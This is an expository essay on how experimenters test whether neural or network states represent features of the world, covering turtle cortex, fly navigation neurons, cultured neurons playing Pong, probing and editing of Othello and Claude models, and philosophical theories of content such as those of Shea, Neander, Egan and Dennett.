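Suppose that half of a group of unresponsive patients can follow commands, and that the test detects 38 per cent of those who can and wrongly flags 5 per cent of those who cannot. A negative result then lowers the probability that a patient can follow commands from 50 to 39 per cent. Strictly, this result is evidence of absence, although Pennartz and colleagues warn that absence of evidence is not. It is still far too weak to justify treating the patient as unaware.

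A similar calculation shows what a decoder's failure rules out. If a decoder is right on 52 of 100 trials, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 42 to 62 per cent. Suppose the monkey was engaged on a fifth of the trials and the decoder was at chance on the rest. Perfect decoding on the engaged trials would then give an overall accuracy of 60 per cent. This is within the plausible range, so the result doesn't rule out perfect decoding when the monkey is engaged. With 520 correct out of 1,000, the upper limit falls to about 55 per cent, which rules out an accuracy above roughly 76 per cent on engaged trials.

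A negative result by itself shows only that this method did not find the feature in these recordings, given the animal's state at the time. The result is more informative if an independent measure shows that the monkey was engaged, if the monkey had to judge ripeness to earn its reward, and if the same recordings reveal another feature of the fruit, such as its size. If the monkey also chose the ripe fruit reliably, something in its brain must have been tracking ripeness or a cue to it, and the experimenter should look in other neurons or try another decoder.

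## Running the tests on animals, neural cultures and artificial networks

Monkeys are convenient subjects because they see the world much as people do. An experimenter can guess that ripeness matters to a monkey, recognise when it reaches for a fruit, and assume that the fruit affects it through its eyes. With a turtle, a fly, a dish of neurons or a language model, the experimenter must first work out what matters to the system, what counts as an action, and how the outside world affects it.

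The target feature should be one that the system has some use for. Baker and colleagues point out that this is harder to judge when a system can take up new goals, because information it has no use for now may become useful later. Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026), in *Just aware enough*, argue that tests of awareness in machines should fit the domain each machine works in. By awareness they mean the ability to process, store and use information for goal-directed action, which need not involve consciousness. They compare the problem to testing crows, which are highly social, and octopuses, which are mostly solitary. The two animals need different information and move in different ways, so a fixed list of tests would be unfair to at least one of them.

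Behaviour also has to be defined differently for each kind of system. A fly's behaviour is directed at a smell if the fly can get back to the smell from different places by different routes. A language model's only behaviour is usually the text it produces, so the experimenter has to check whether changing the feature changes the text in the right way.

Finally, the experimenter must decide where the system ends. For most animals, the sensors and muscles form a natural boundary, though Baker and colleagues note that some researchers extend the system to include the body or even parts of the environment. The choice matters more for a swarm of drones. A radio message from one drone to another is stimulation at the sensors if the system is the receiving drone, but an internal state if the system is the whole swarm. Meertens and colleagues warn that tests on individual drones can miss what the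 swarm can do.

### Unexpected positions in turtle cortex

Turtles often turn their heads, so the image of a stationary object keeps moving across the retina. *View-invariant representations in ancestral cortex* (Becker, Leberstein and Shein-Idelson, 2025) tested whether activity in the turtle's dorsal cortex follows an object's position in the room despite this movement. The dorsal cortex is a three-layered sheet that receives visual signals, and many biologists consider it the counterpart of the mammalian neocortex.

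Each turtle sat about 15 centimetres from a screen with its shell fixed and its head free. A white triangle appeared for two seconds at a time, with five seconds between appearances. It appeared in the same position in about nine trials out of ten and somewhere else in the rest. Psychologists call this an oddball design. If the brain gets used to the common position, the rare one should evoke a stronger response.

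The researchers recorded local field potentials between 80 and 580 milliseconds after the triangle appeared. The shape of the response varied from turtle to turtle, so they reduced each response to a single number, its value along the dimension on which that session's responses varied most. The rare position evoked a reliably different response in 28 of 50 sessions, and in at least one session for 10 of the 11 turtles. Responses in the first ten trials of a session, when every position was new, were also distinctive.

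The common position did not evoke a stronger response just after a rare one, so a change from the previous trial could not by itself explain the stronger response to rare positions. A control in which all positions were equally frequent showed that differences between places on the screen could not explain it either. The effect also appeared in three other turtles that saw a turtle's head rising from a picture of their home pond.

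The target feature here is whether something has appeared in an unusual place, and the main nuisance feature is where its image falls on the retina. The researchers compared trials on which the turtle's head pointed more than 15 degrees left of its average direction with trials on which it pointed more than 15 degrees right. This moved the image by at least 30 degrees unless the eyes compensated, and a head-mounted camera used in 12 sessions with three turtles showed that they did not. The response did not differ reliably between left and right, and the difference between rare and common positions was much larger.

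When the triangle was in its usual place, the first look from a new angle did not evoke a strong response. It should have if the cortex had got used to the triangle separately for each viewing angle. Head movements with nothing on the screen, which change the whole retinal image, also evoked weaker responses than the triangle did.

This is good evidence of invariance to gaze, with two reservations. First, the analysis of head angles included only sessions that had already shown a reliable effect of the rare position, so finding that effect was partly guaranteed, although finding no difference between left and right was not. Second, when a turtle turns its head, the triangle and the edges of the screen move across the retina together, so the triangle's position relative to those edges hardly changes. The response could depend on this relative position, which is a property of the image, rather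 than on the triangle's position in the room. Moving the screen between trials while keeping the triangle in the same place in the room would distinguish these possibilities.

The response is also stronger when the triangle is in an unusual position, whichever position that is, so it may carry little information about where the triangle is. Becker and colleagues suggest that the area could help detect events that need attention. If so, attention may be part of what they measured rather than something they needed to hold constant.

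The study did not test whether the turtles used the response. Their head and eye movements were no faster on rare trials than on common ones. This helps rule out movement as the cause of the stronger response, but it also means the turtles showed no sign of behaving differently when the triangle was unusual. A researcher could reward turtles for approaching whichever of two places is new, then silence the dorsal cortex and see whether they still choose correctly.

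The result also affects where to look for invariance in an unfamiliar brain. In mammals, invariance seems to build up over many stages of visual processing. The turtle's dorsal cortex receives visual signals directly from the thalamus, so it is both an early stage and the last one before the turtle's counterpart of the hippocampus. An experimenter who assumed that early areas only follow the retinal image would not have looked for invariance there.

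### A fly that returns to a smell

A fly following the smell of fruit through moving air often loses it. Siliciano, Minni and colleagues (2026), in *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila*, studied how fruit flies find it again. They fixed each fly in place on a floating ball, in the dark, in front of a nozzle that blew air at it. The equipment turned the nozzle as the fly walked, and it added the smell of cider vinegar whenever the fly's virtual position was inside a corridor 50 millimetres wide. Outside the corridor, the fly could feel the wind but could not sense where the smell was.

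The flies followed the edge of the corridor. They spent about five seconds inside on average, left, and came back, sometimes after wandering hundreds of millimetres away. Their paths back were shorter and straighter than their paths out. Random paths that the researchers built from the same steps and turns took much longer to return to the corridor. When the corridor lay at 45 or 90 degrees to the wind, the flies still followed it, so they were not just walking at a fixed angle to the wind.

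In another experiment, the researchers removed the corridor while each fly was outside it. The flies kept heading in the direction that had previously led them back, even when this took them hundreds of millimetres from their last contact with the smell. This is a plausible example of misrepresentation, because the flies behaved as if the edge were still there.

To find an internal state behind this behaviour, the team recorded from FC2 neurons in the fan-shaped body, a part of the insect brain involved in navigation. These neurons form a row, and the position of the most active group indicates a direction. A separate set, the EPG neurons, indicates the direction the fly is facing. The researchers recorded both sets while six flies followed a corridor that kept moving further away. While a fly was inside the smell and just after it left, the FC2 signal matched its heading. The signal then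 swung towards the edge of the corridor several seconds before the fly turned that way. When the researchers silenced FC2 neurons with light, flies made fewer successful returns.

Silencing alone cannot show that the neurons supply a direction, since a fly might need them just to walk normally. Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, had already tested this more directly. Their flies walked at a steady angle to a bright bar, which served as a distant landmark like the sun. When the researchers suddenly moved the bar by 90 degrees, the EPG signal moved by about 90 degrees as well, but the FC2 signal stayed where it was, and the fly turned back towards its old course. (The analysis covered only trials on which the fly did turn back, because on other trials it might have changed its goal.)

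They then used light to activate FC2 neurons at one of two places about half a row apart. If position in the row indicates a direction, the flies should have walked in two roughly opposite directions. The directions differed by 166 degrees on average. In flies without the light-sensitive protein, the same light had no comparable effect. Activating the same place sent different flies in different directions relative to the bar, as expected, because each fly's compass neurons have their own arbitrary alignment with the scene. An experimenter therefore has to calibrate each fly to learn which direction a given FC2 neuron indicates.

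Together, the two studies show that the state holds steady when the visual scene moves, predicts a turn towards something the fly can't currently sense, and changes the fly's course when altered. This is much of the evidence an experimenter would want. However, these neurons also indicate a direction when there is no smell, so their activity seems closer to "go that way" than to "the smell is that way". Like a desire, it might have conditions for success rather than for accuracy. A researcher could test this by training flies to avoid the vinegar. The signal would still point towards the corridor if it is about where the smell is, but away from it if it is about where to go.

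### Neurons in a dish

Neural cultures lack the bodies and needs that animals have. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, tested cultures of mouse and human cortical neurons grown on electrode-covered chips. Each chip held about a million cells, according to *Playing Brains*, an essay on the ethics of the work. The team connected each culture to a simplified version of the arcade game Pong and called the system DishBrain.

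Eight electrodes delivered pulses to a "sensory" region. The ball's height determined which electrodes were active, and the pulses sped up from 4 to 40 times a second as the ball got closer. Activity in two "motor" regions moved the paddle up or down. If the paddle hit the ball, the culture received a brief, regular burst of pulses. If it missed, the culture received irregular pulses for four seconds, and then the ball set off again in a random direction. This feedback was based on the free energy principle, a theory that living systems act to make their inputs less surprising. If the theory is right, the neurons should change their activity in ways that avoid the irregular pulses.

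The researchers compared the first five minutes of play with the next fifteen over 399 sessions. Both mouse and human cultures made more consecutive hits in the later period. Chips without cells did not improve, nor did random simulated players or cultures that received no information about the ball. By the end, both kinds of culture did better than all of these controls, although the human cultures had started worse than most of them.

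A second experiment varied the feedback. Cultures improved over time when irregular pulses followed a miss, but not when silence followed or when the ball bounced and play continued without feedback. Cultures that received silence still did better in the later period than those with no feedback, so the disorder of the pulses may not fully explain the effect of feedback.

The feedback conditions make it hard to attribute the improvement to the electrodes or the software, but the statistics are probably less decisive than they look. The 138 sessions with human cells came from only 11 cultures, and the extremely small p-value for their improvement is consistent with a calculation that treated all the sessions as independent.

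Most of the controversy was over the word "sentience" in the title. Kagan and colleagues defined it as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. The word ordinarily means being able to feel, and a thermostat that learns its owner's habits would arguably meet their definition. The Science Media Centre (2022) quoted the neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones, who liked the work but described the results as "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses". In the letter *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, thirty researchers (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023) discussed why so many scientists had reacted badly to the paper.

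Kagan's team replied in the same issue of the journal. They agreed that accurate communication matters, said they had taken care not to oversell the work, and invited other scientists to help agree on a shared vocabulary. Stating a definition helps careful readers avoid misunderstanding a paper, but does little for people who see only the title.

The result does not pass either family of test. The study did not vary the ball's appearance. A given height always activated the same electrodes, so the study could not distinguish a state that followed the ball's height from one that followed those electrodes. A later experiment could switch to different electrodes partway through and check whether any pattern of activity stayed the same for the same height.

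The tests of behaviour have a different problem, because the paddle's movement was calculated from the neurons' firing, so activity in the motor regions predicts it by design. For an informative test, researchers would have to find a state elsewhere in the culture that carries information about the ball's height, then show that the paddle goes to the wrong place on trials when that state is wrong. Activity in the sensory and motor regions was more strongly correlated during play than at rest, but pulses spreading through the culture could excite both regions at once without one passing information to the other. The researchers altered the culture's inputs and feedback, but not a state that supposedly represented the ball.

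The boundary between the system and its environment is also uncertain, and nothing in the cells settles where it lies. If the software that turns the ball's height into pulses belongs to the environment, then the neurons receive only pulses and would have to infer the ball. If the software belongs to the system, it works like a retina that the experimenters designed.

### Reading and editing a board game

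Artificial networks remove many of the practical difficulties. A researcher can record every unit, run the same input twice without noise, and change any activation without a drug or an electrode. Decoders trained on a network's activations are usually called probes. Activation editing means stopping a network partway through its calculation, changing some activations, and running the later layers on the result.

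In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues used both techniques on a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They trained it on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which players place black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board and flip any opposing discs they trap. The network's only task was to predict a legal next move. The researchers gave it no picture of the board and no information that a board existed.

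The target feature was the content of each square, the internal state was the network's activations, and the behaviour was its prediction. Nonlinear probes misidentified the content of 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with 26.2 per cent when the network had random weights, so training had produced most of the structure that the probes found. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, so the experiment also tests whether the internal state stays similar when the history of the game varies.

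To test whether the network used this information, the team edited its activations until a probe decoded a board with one disc changed. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves left out as errors. The predictions averaged about 2.7 errors without the edit and about 0.1 with it. The method worked equally well for boards that no legal game could reach, so the network was not just retrieving games from its training data.

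Simple linear probes had done badly, which suggested that the board was stored in a complicated form. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the probes had been trained to detect the wrong feature. The network tracks whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. Suppose an activation is +1 for the current player's discs and −1 for the opponent's. A black disc then gives +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's, and a white disc gives the reverse, so both average 0. A linear probe for colour would find nothing, while one for "mine or theirs" would work perfectly. The experimenters had picked the feature that people would use, a problem that also arises in tests on unfamiliar animals.

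Another rival feature is the set of legal moves. Many different boards allow the same moves, and the network can succeed by tracking only the moves. In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained Othello networks further to produce whole boards. When the networks got a board wrong, their version often allowed the same legal moves as the right one. The probes show that the networks contain information about the board, but this result suggests that they distinguish boards best when the difference changes which moves are legal next.

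Comparing a network with a brain would not settle such questions. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose that a model of the brain should match an animal's internal states about as closely as another animal's do. They report that some models of monkey visual cortex already come close on standard tests. This is a sensible standard for modelling brains, but it compares two systems with each other rather than with the world, so they would still match if both followed the same coincidental property of the pictures.

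### Editing larger models

Othello has a fixed board and strict rules, so experiments on Othello models don't show whether similar methods work on models trained on ordinary text. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic applied such methods to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. They trained a second network to break the model's activations down into about 30 million simpler components, many of which become active for a recognisable concept, such as Texas or smallness.

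Researchers asked a language model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Some of the active components were specific to one language, but those for smallness and for opposites were largely the same in all three. This tests similarity by varying the wording while keeping the meaning the same. The researchers then replaced the components for "small" with those for "hot", and the model answered with a word for "cold" in the language of the question. When they replaced the components for opposites with those for synonyms, the model gave a word similar in meaning to "small".

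In another experiment, the model had to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it normally answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the components for Texas with those for California, taken from a sentence about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". Like the current in MT, the edit changed the answer in the specific way that would be expected if the components represented Texas and California. The researchers said that their method gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so these examples show that such effects are possible but not how common they are.

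Researchers have also edited vision networks. A 2025 study by Yihao Li and colleagues asked whether these networks represent which parts of a picture belong to the same object. In some networks, probes could tell with more than 90 per cent accuracy whether two patches came from the same object, and removing this information made the networks perform worse. Colour and texture alone are imperfect guides to where objects begin and end, so this feature is more distal than most of what a network could copy from the pixels.

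These experiments rarely control for an equivalent of inattention. In a language model, the closer parallel is a prompt that makes some other feature relevant. The transformer mechanism called attention is different, because it moves information between positions in the text whatever the task is. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that linear probes could read the latitude and longitude of places from a model's activations when it processed their names. Asking about the location made little difference to the probes' accuracy, but putting random words before the name reduced it considerably, and writing the name in capitals reduced it somewhat. A probe's failure in one context is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

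### Whether states learned from text can be about the world

The word "Sacramento" often appears near the words "California" and "capital". A critic can accept all the editing results and still say that the model's states are about words, because the model received only words.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller defended a version of this view in 2020 with a thought experiment. Two people on separate islands send messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns, and begins to answer in place of one of them. It might manage small talk, but it couldn't help if the other person were attacked by a bear and asked how to make a weapon from sticks, because it has no idea what bears or sticks are. Stevan Harnad, who named the symbol grounding problem in 1990, similarly argues that at least some words have to get their meaning from sensing and acting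 on things.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière call the version of the problem that affects neural networks the vector grounding problem, because the internal states of these networks are vectors, or lists of numbers. They separate several senses of "grounding" and argue that the important one is reference, meaning a state's connection to the thing it is about. On their account, a state needs two things to refer:

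- It must carry information about something in the world through an appropriate causal connection.
- It must have a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information.

They argue that language models can satisfy both conditions without cameras or bodies. People write about places they have visited, so the text carries information about those places. Training then preserves the internal states that help the model succeed. The case is easiest to make for models trained further with rewards for accurate answers, since their success depends partly on facts about the world and not only on predicting the next word.

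In 2025 Luciano Floridi and colleagues argued that language models get around the grounding problem instead of solving it, because they rely on content that people have already connected to the world. Language models also may not meet the function condition. The people who reward a model's answers read text, and they may reward what sounds right. The states that training preserves would then have the function of tracking what readers find convincing.

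Probing alone cannot settle whether a network's internal states are about the external world, because the experimenter supplies the link to the world when labelling the probe's training data. A list of Othello moves fits the real board and its mirror image equally well if the square names are mirrored too. The network's states therefore capture the board's structure but don't determine which side is the left.

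An experiment can still make some of the training text disagree with the world. Suppose towns A, B and C lie in that order along a straight road. A researcher trains a model on thousands of sentences which imply that the drive from A to B takes 30 minutes and the drive from B to C takes 40. The training text also says 100 times, falsely, that C is 20 minutes from A. A state that copied the most common direct statement would place C 20 minutes from A, while one that represented the road would place it 70 minutes away. If a probe gave 70, and editing the state changed the model's answers about journeys from C to other towns in a consistent way, it would be hard to argue that the state only copied a familiar phrase.

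A defender of the text-only view could answer that the state still summarises text, in this case the other sentences. The researcher could then vary the source of the feedback, starting with two copies of a model that make the same errors about a set of places. One copy would be rewarded for matching a reference book that contains those errors, and the other for matching fresh measurements. The researcher would then test both copies on places that neither had received feedback on. If only the second copy's states moved towards the true positions, and its answers moved with them, this would support Mollo and Millière's claim that feedback can tie a state to the world. If both copies only memorised the rewarded answers, the result would count against the claim for these models.

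A third approach is to connect a trained model to an environment and test how much of the connection it had already learned. In 2022 Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave language models a few examples that linked words such as "left" to positions in a simple grid written as text, then tested them on direction words missing from the examples. They also rotated the grids, so that answers memorised from ordinary text would be wrong. The largest model could often extend the links to the new words, though far from perfectly. This suggests that models learn from text how directions relate to one another, and that a few examples can then link those directions to the grid.

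Some models track a property of the text itself. In 2025 Wes Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in a passage with a fixed width. The model receives text in chunks of varying length, so it has to work out how many characters the line already contains. The researchers found activations that followed this count, and editing them changed where the model broke the line. Certain unusual strings of characters disrupted the count, much as an optical illusion disrupts judgements of length. The state passes both families of test, but it is about the line of text. Passing the tests therefore does not by itself show that a state is about something outside the text, and the experimenter still has to vary the text and the outside feature separately.

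### How the cases compare

In the table, "no" means only that a study did not include the test. The fly's row combines the two studies of FC2 neurons.

| System | Similarity shown | Behaviour predicted | Intervention done | Attention controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle cortex (Becker and colleagues) | Yes, across gaze directions | No | No | No, and novelty may attract it |
| Fly FC2 neurons (Siliciano and colleagues; Mussells Pires and colleagues) | Yes, when the scene moved | Yes, seconds before the turn | Yes, silencing and activation | Partly, because the flies were actively navigating |
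| Cultured neurons (Kagan and colleagues) | No | Only by design | Inputs and feedback only | No |
| Othello network | Yes, across move histories | Yes, legal moves | Yes, editing single squares | Not needed, because every prediction depends on the board |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes, across three languages | Yes, the next word | Yes, swapping components | No, because the prompts asked about the feature |

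The fly and the two artificial networks have the most complete rows, but they leave different questions open. Researchers know exactly which smell and wind the fly is exposed to, but they have yet to establish whether its neurons describe where the smell is or only specify where to go. They can edit a language model's states far more precisely than a fly's, but the model is connected to Texas only through what people have written.

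## Judging what a positive result shows about content and conscious experience

Suppose a state in the monkey's brain passes both kinds of test. It stays much the same for ripe fruit in sun and in shade, it is wrong on the trials when the monkey is wrong, and stimulating the neurons makes the monkey reach for unripe fruit. A sceptic can accept this and still deny that the state is about ripeness, or that the monkey experiences anything when it looks at the fruit. Whether the state is about ripeness depends on what gives a state its content, and whether the monkey experiences anything depends on how content is related to experience, which philosophers understand even less well.

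### Similarity and truth

The belief that a fruit is ripe is true if the fruit is ripe and false if it isn't. Similarity comes in degrees, so it doesn't divide cases into true and false. For this reason, Jacobson argues in *Anxiety about the internal*, a post on a philosophy blog, that representational similarity analysis does not reveal the kind of content beliefs have. She thinks neuroscientists use "representation" in an older sense, in which a thing represents whatever it copies or exemplifies. A paint sample represents the colour of her study in this sense, but it isn't about her study.

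A table of distances between states, like the amount of information in the prism glasses example, cannot show that an animal has its states the wrong way round. Suppose two neurons in one monkey fire at (5, 1) for ripe fruit and (1, 5) for unripe fruit, and the matching neurons in a second monkey do the reverse. The distance between the two states is 5.7 in both animals, so their tables are identical. But if later areas in both brains treat (5, 1) as "ripe", the first monkey will choose well and the second will choose badly every time.

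A commenter on Jacobson's post replied that similarity can at least affect how accurate a representation is, provided that something settles its target. A toddler's blocky toy plane and a hobbyist's detailed model may both represent the same aircraft, and the hobbyist's is more accurate. This seems right, but something other than similarity has to make that aircraft the target. Most philosophers who think that brain states have content look for what settles the target in how the system uses the state or in what the state is for.

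### Adding use or biological function

Facchin, in *Neural Representations Unobserved*, sets out a widely accepted account by the philosopher Paweł Gładziejewski. On this account, a structure represents a target by resembling it only if it meets four conditions:

- Its parts are related to one another as the parts of the target are.
- This resemblance guides the system's actions towards the target, so a closer resemblance makes success more likely.
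- It can guide action even when the target is not affecting it.
- The system can detect when the representation is wrong.

A street map of Tokyo meets all four conditions, since a traveller can use it to plan a route while in Buenos Aires and will notice an error in the map if they get lost. The fruit flies walked towards a scented corridor after the experimenters had removed it, which is some evidence for the third condition. It is weaker evidence for the fourth, because the flies kept going for hundreds of millimetres.

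Facchin argues that nobody has observed neural activity that meets these conditions. One difficulty is that a single representation has to resemble its target part by part, as the dots on a map correspond to towns, but representational similarity analysis compares many separate states with many stimuli. No single state need have parts that match the parts of a fruit. Facchin also rejects the possible reply that the whole set of possible states is one map on which each state is a point. His argument concerns only representations that work like maps, so it leaves open whether a state can represent ripeness in some other way.

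Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, allows that states can get their content in more than one way. His account starts with outcomes that a system produces reliably in varied circumstances, and that natural selection, learning or the system's own survival has stabilised. A state's content is the condition whose correlation or structural correspondence with the state explains how the system achieves those outcomes. Suppose a monkey has learned to pick fruit because ripe fruit tastes sweet, and an internal state that occurs when fruit is ripe helps it do so. The state also correlates with the fruit's age, but age explains the monkey's success only because older fruit tends to be riper, so the state represents ripeness.

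If Shea is right, similarity tests show whether the system could exploit a relation, and interventions show whether it does. Neither kind of test shows which past successes made the system work this way. The experimenter knows much of that history for a trained animal, from the schedule of rewards, but has to infer it for a wild one.

Karen Neander holds instead that a simple sensory state represents the feature it has the function of responding to. That function depends on which responses natural selection favoured in the animal's ancestors. The state misrepresents when something else sets it off. Similarity tests come closer to measuring content on her theory than on Shea's because they identify the features that a state responds to, but they cannot show which of those responses selection favoured.

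### The frog and the pellet

In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues recorded from the nerve fibres that connect a frog's eye to its brain. Some fibres responded strongly when a small dark object moved into view and hardly at all when the whole background moved. The researchers were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers". Frogs snap at small dark moving objects, including pellets that are not food, but ignore motionless flies. Philosophers have argued for decades over whether the state that triggers the snap is about flies, food, or small dark moving things.

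Experiments can eliminate many other candidates. The weak response to a moving background rules out "anything that moves". Some toads' responses tracked an object's real size despite large changes in its image, which suggests a way to rule out "an image of a certain size on the retina". Interventions can also identify part of the content. In 1973 David Ingle removed the optic tectum on one side of frogs' brains, and fibres from the eye grew into the tectum on the other side. The frogs then snapped at a position that mirrored the prey's actual position. On any of the three readings, the frogs were wrong about where their target was.

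The experiments do not choose among the three readings, because each of them is compatible with everything the frog does:

| What the frog sees | What it does | If the state means "fly" | If it means "food" | If it means "small dark moving thing" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving fly | Snaps | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Moving edible beetle | Snaps | False alarm | Correct | Correct |
| Moving pellet | Snaps | False alarm | False alarm | Correct |
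| Motionless fly | Ignores it | Miss | Miss | Correct |
| Motionless pellet | Ignores it | Correct | Correct | Correct |

The readings differ only over which of the frog's responses are mistakes. An experimenter who always picks the feature with the highest sensitivity will favour whichever reading makes the frog wrong least often. With equal numbers of flies and pellets, half of each moving, the state would have a sensitivity of 1 to movement and 0 to whether the object was a fly, so this rule would pick movement. If the frog also snapped at drifting seeds, the rule would add drifting seeds to the content, and the frog would never be wrong.

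Neander takes the content of the frog's signal to be "small dark moving thing", or something close to it, because that is what the frog's visual system can detect. Heemskerk (2025) similarly argues in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* that the presence of flies may improve a toad's chance of feeding even if the toad can decode only the presence of little black dots. Millikan's theory supports "food", because the mechanism that uses the signal benefits the frog only when the tongue brings back something nutritious. Shea's account seems to support "food" as well, because detecting small dark things keeps a frog alive only where most of them are edible. Jerry Fodor objected that natural selection could not distinguish between these contents, since the frogs that caught flies were the same frogs that caught small dark things.

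More experiments could still help. In 1960 Jane Brower and colleagues found that toads stung by bumblebees later refused bumblebees and harmless robber flies that looked like them. If this learning stopped the state in the tectum from occurring when a bumblebee flew past, "small dark moving thing" would be a poor description of the state's content. If the state still occurred and another circuit blocked the snap, that description could still be correct. But researchers will not be able to tell from recordings alone whether a frog that swallows a pellet has made a mistake about food or has correctly detected a small dark thing that turned out to be inedible.

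### Whether content is only a gloss

Frances Egan thinks neuroscience doesn't need an answer. As Heemskerk reports her view, a complete explanation of how an animal performs a task has three parts: the mathematical function that a mechanism computes, the structures and processes that compute it, and the features of the world that normally vary with the mechanism's states. On this view, content is a gloss that scientists add to connect the explanation with what their readers care about. A frog researcher might write "fly detector" for readers interested in feeding and "convexity detector" for readers interested in optics.

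Egan holds that content would be part of the theory itself only if scientists used it to tell one kind of state from another, and if a natural relation, rather than the scientists' convenience, determined what the content was. She argues that neither condition holds. On her view, both families of test measure something real, namely what a state varies with and what it causes. Saying that the state is about ripeness helps readers understand those results but explains nothing more.

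Heemskerk accepts Egan's two conditions and argues that an experiment by Le Chang and Doris Tsao meets them. In 2017, Chang and Tsao reported recordings from face-selective regions of the macaque brain. They had marked landmarks on photographs of 200 faces and used these landmarks to describe any face with 25 numbers for its shape and 25 for its appearance, such as skin texture and tone. Most cells in the middle face regions responded to shape, while most in a region further forward responded to appearance. Each cell's response was roughly a weighted sum of the face's 50 numbers.

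In a simplified example with two numbers of each kind, a face has the shape (1, 2) and the appearance (3, −1).

| Cell | Weights on shape | Weights on appearance | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape cell | 0.8, 0.6 | 0, 0 | 0.8 + 1.2 = 2.0 |
| Appearance cell | 0, 0 | 0.8, 0.6 | 2.4 − 0.6 = 1.8 |

Both cells do the same kind of calculation. Heemskerk argues that Chang and Tsao distinguished them by what the numbers stood for (their content), and that nobody could explain how monkeys recognise faces without mentioning that content.

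Egan could answer that different weights make different functions, and that the link between the weights and the face is one of the natural correlations she already includes. Heemskerk replies that the mathematics doesn't explain why a cell has its particular weights, and that correlation is too loose to explain recognition. Faces usually occur with hands, for example, but hands play no part in recognising a face. He therefore limits content to what earlier stages of the brain can detect and later stages can decode. Suppose a neuron fires at 50 spikes a second for green and 100 for blue, but every later neuron treats any rate above 50 as 50. An experimenter can tell the two colours apart from the neuron's firing, but the rest of the brain cannot, so the difference is not part of what the neuron represents to the animal.

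This requirement makes a positive result harder to obtain. Chang and Tsao could reconstruct the face a monkey was looking at from about 200 cells, which shows that a simple readout would work, but Heemskerk admits it was still a hypothesis that the monkey's own brain uses one. He also concedes that "face" is only a gloss here, because the experimenters precisely defined shape and appearance but not a face. His reply seems to succeed against the claim that content never explains anything, but the contents it defends are narrower than the ones researchers usually report. The state in the monkey's brain might turn out to be about a particular mixture of hue and shininess, and "ripeness" would be only a gloss on it.

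### Whether content depends on an interpreter

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires if an observer can reliably predict its behaviour by attributing them to it. He called this way of predicting the intentional stance. He thought the attributions capture real patterns in what the system does, which an observer who refused to use them would miss. But he denied that there is any deeper fact about content for experiments to uncover.

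In a 1987 essay, Dennett imagined scientists moving an endangered species of fly-catching frog to a zoo with no flies, where keepers launch food pellets past the frogs. The frogs catch the pellets and breed, and eventually none has ever seen a fly. Nothing in the frogs' brains had to change when they moved, but after enough generations "pellet of food" describes what their eyes signal better than "fly" does. Dennett thought there was no exact moment when the content changed.

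If Dennett was right, the tests measure how useful it is to attribute a content, for example how well the attribution predicts what the monkey will do in new light, with a new lever, or after a large meal. He applied the intentional stance to whole animals, so tests on internal states would help explain why the stance works but would not decide whether it applies. If a monkey always chose well but no decoder could find a signal for ripeness in its brain, Dennett could still say that the monkey knew which fruit was ripe.

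In 1981, Ned Block objected to views of this kind on the grounds that a machine could behave intelligently by looking up every response in an enormous table. An observer would attribute the same beliefs to the machine as to a person. An experimenter could tell them apart by intervening on their internal states. Changing one entry in the table would alter one answer, whereas changing a person's belief about where a town is would alter their answers about every route through it. This difference is a good reason to think that we can learn something about content from the internal tests that we can't learn from behaviour alone.

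### Pictures that people report not seeing

A state can have content without its owner being aware of it. In *Informative neural representations of unseen contents during higher-order processing in human brains*, Mei, Santana and Soto (2022) used a brain scanner to look for such states. Seven people each completed 1,728 trials over six days. On each trial, one of 96 pictures appeared briefly between bursts of visual noise. The person judged whether it showed something animate or inanimate, then reported whether they had no experience of it, a brief glimpse or a clear experience. The experimenters kept adjusting how long the pictures appeared, to produce many trials on which people reported no experience.

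Classifiers could decode the unseen pictures from activity along the visual pathway and in parietal and frontal areas. Classifiers trained on pictures that people saw also worked on pictures they did not see. This is cross-condition decoding in which awareness differs between the conditions. Display time differed too, averaging 47 milliseconds when people saw the pictures clearly and 25 milliseconds when they reported seeing nothing.

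Mei and Soto (2025), in *Brain Representation in Conscious and Unconscious Vision*, analysed the same recordings with a form of representational similarity analysis. They trained a model to predict one person's brain activity from an artificial vision network's description of each picture. They then applied the model to another person and compared the predicted distances between pictures with those measured from that person's brain activity. The predictions were better than chance in visual, parietal and frontal areas, for unseen pictures as well as seen ones. The effects were very small, with correlations on the brain maps shown on a scale from 0 to 0.03. Training on one person and testing on another gave 42 pairings from seven people, but each person appeared in 12 of them, so the pairings provide much less evidence than 42 separate people would.

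Participants may also have partly seen some of the "unseen" pictures. Three of the seven judged animacy better than chance on those trials. They may have used information without awareness, or had faint impressions that they preferred to call guesses. Mei and Soto therefore repeated the analysis with the other four. The comparison of distances still found a match in visual, parietal and frontal areas. The classifiers still succeeded in visual and parietal areas but no longer in prefrontal cortex, perhaps because four people form only 12 pairings. The prefrontal result matters because Mei and Soto suggest that their findings count against the global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when a network including frontal and parietal areas broadcasts it widely.

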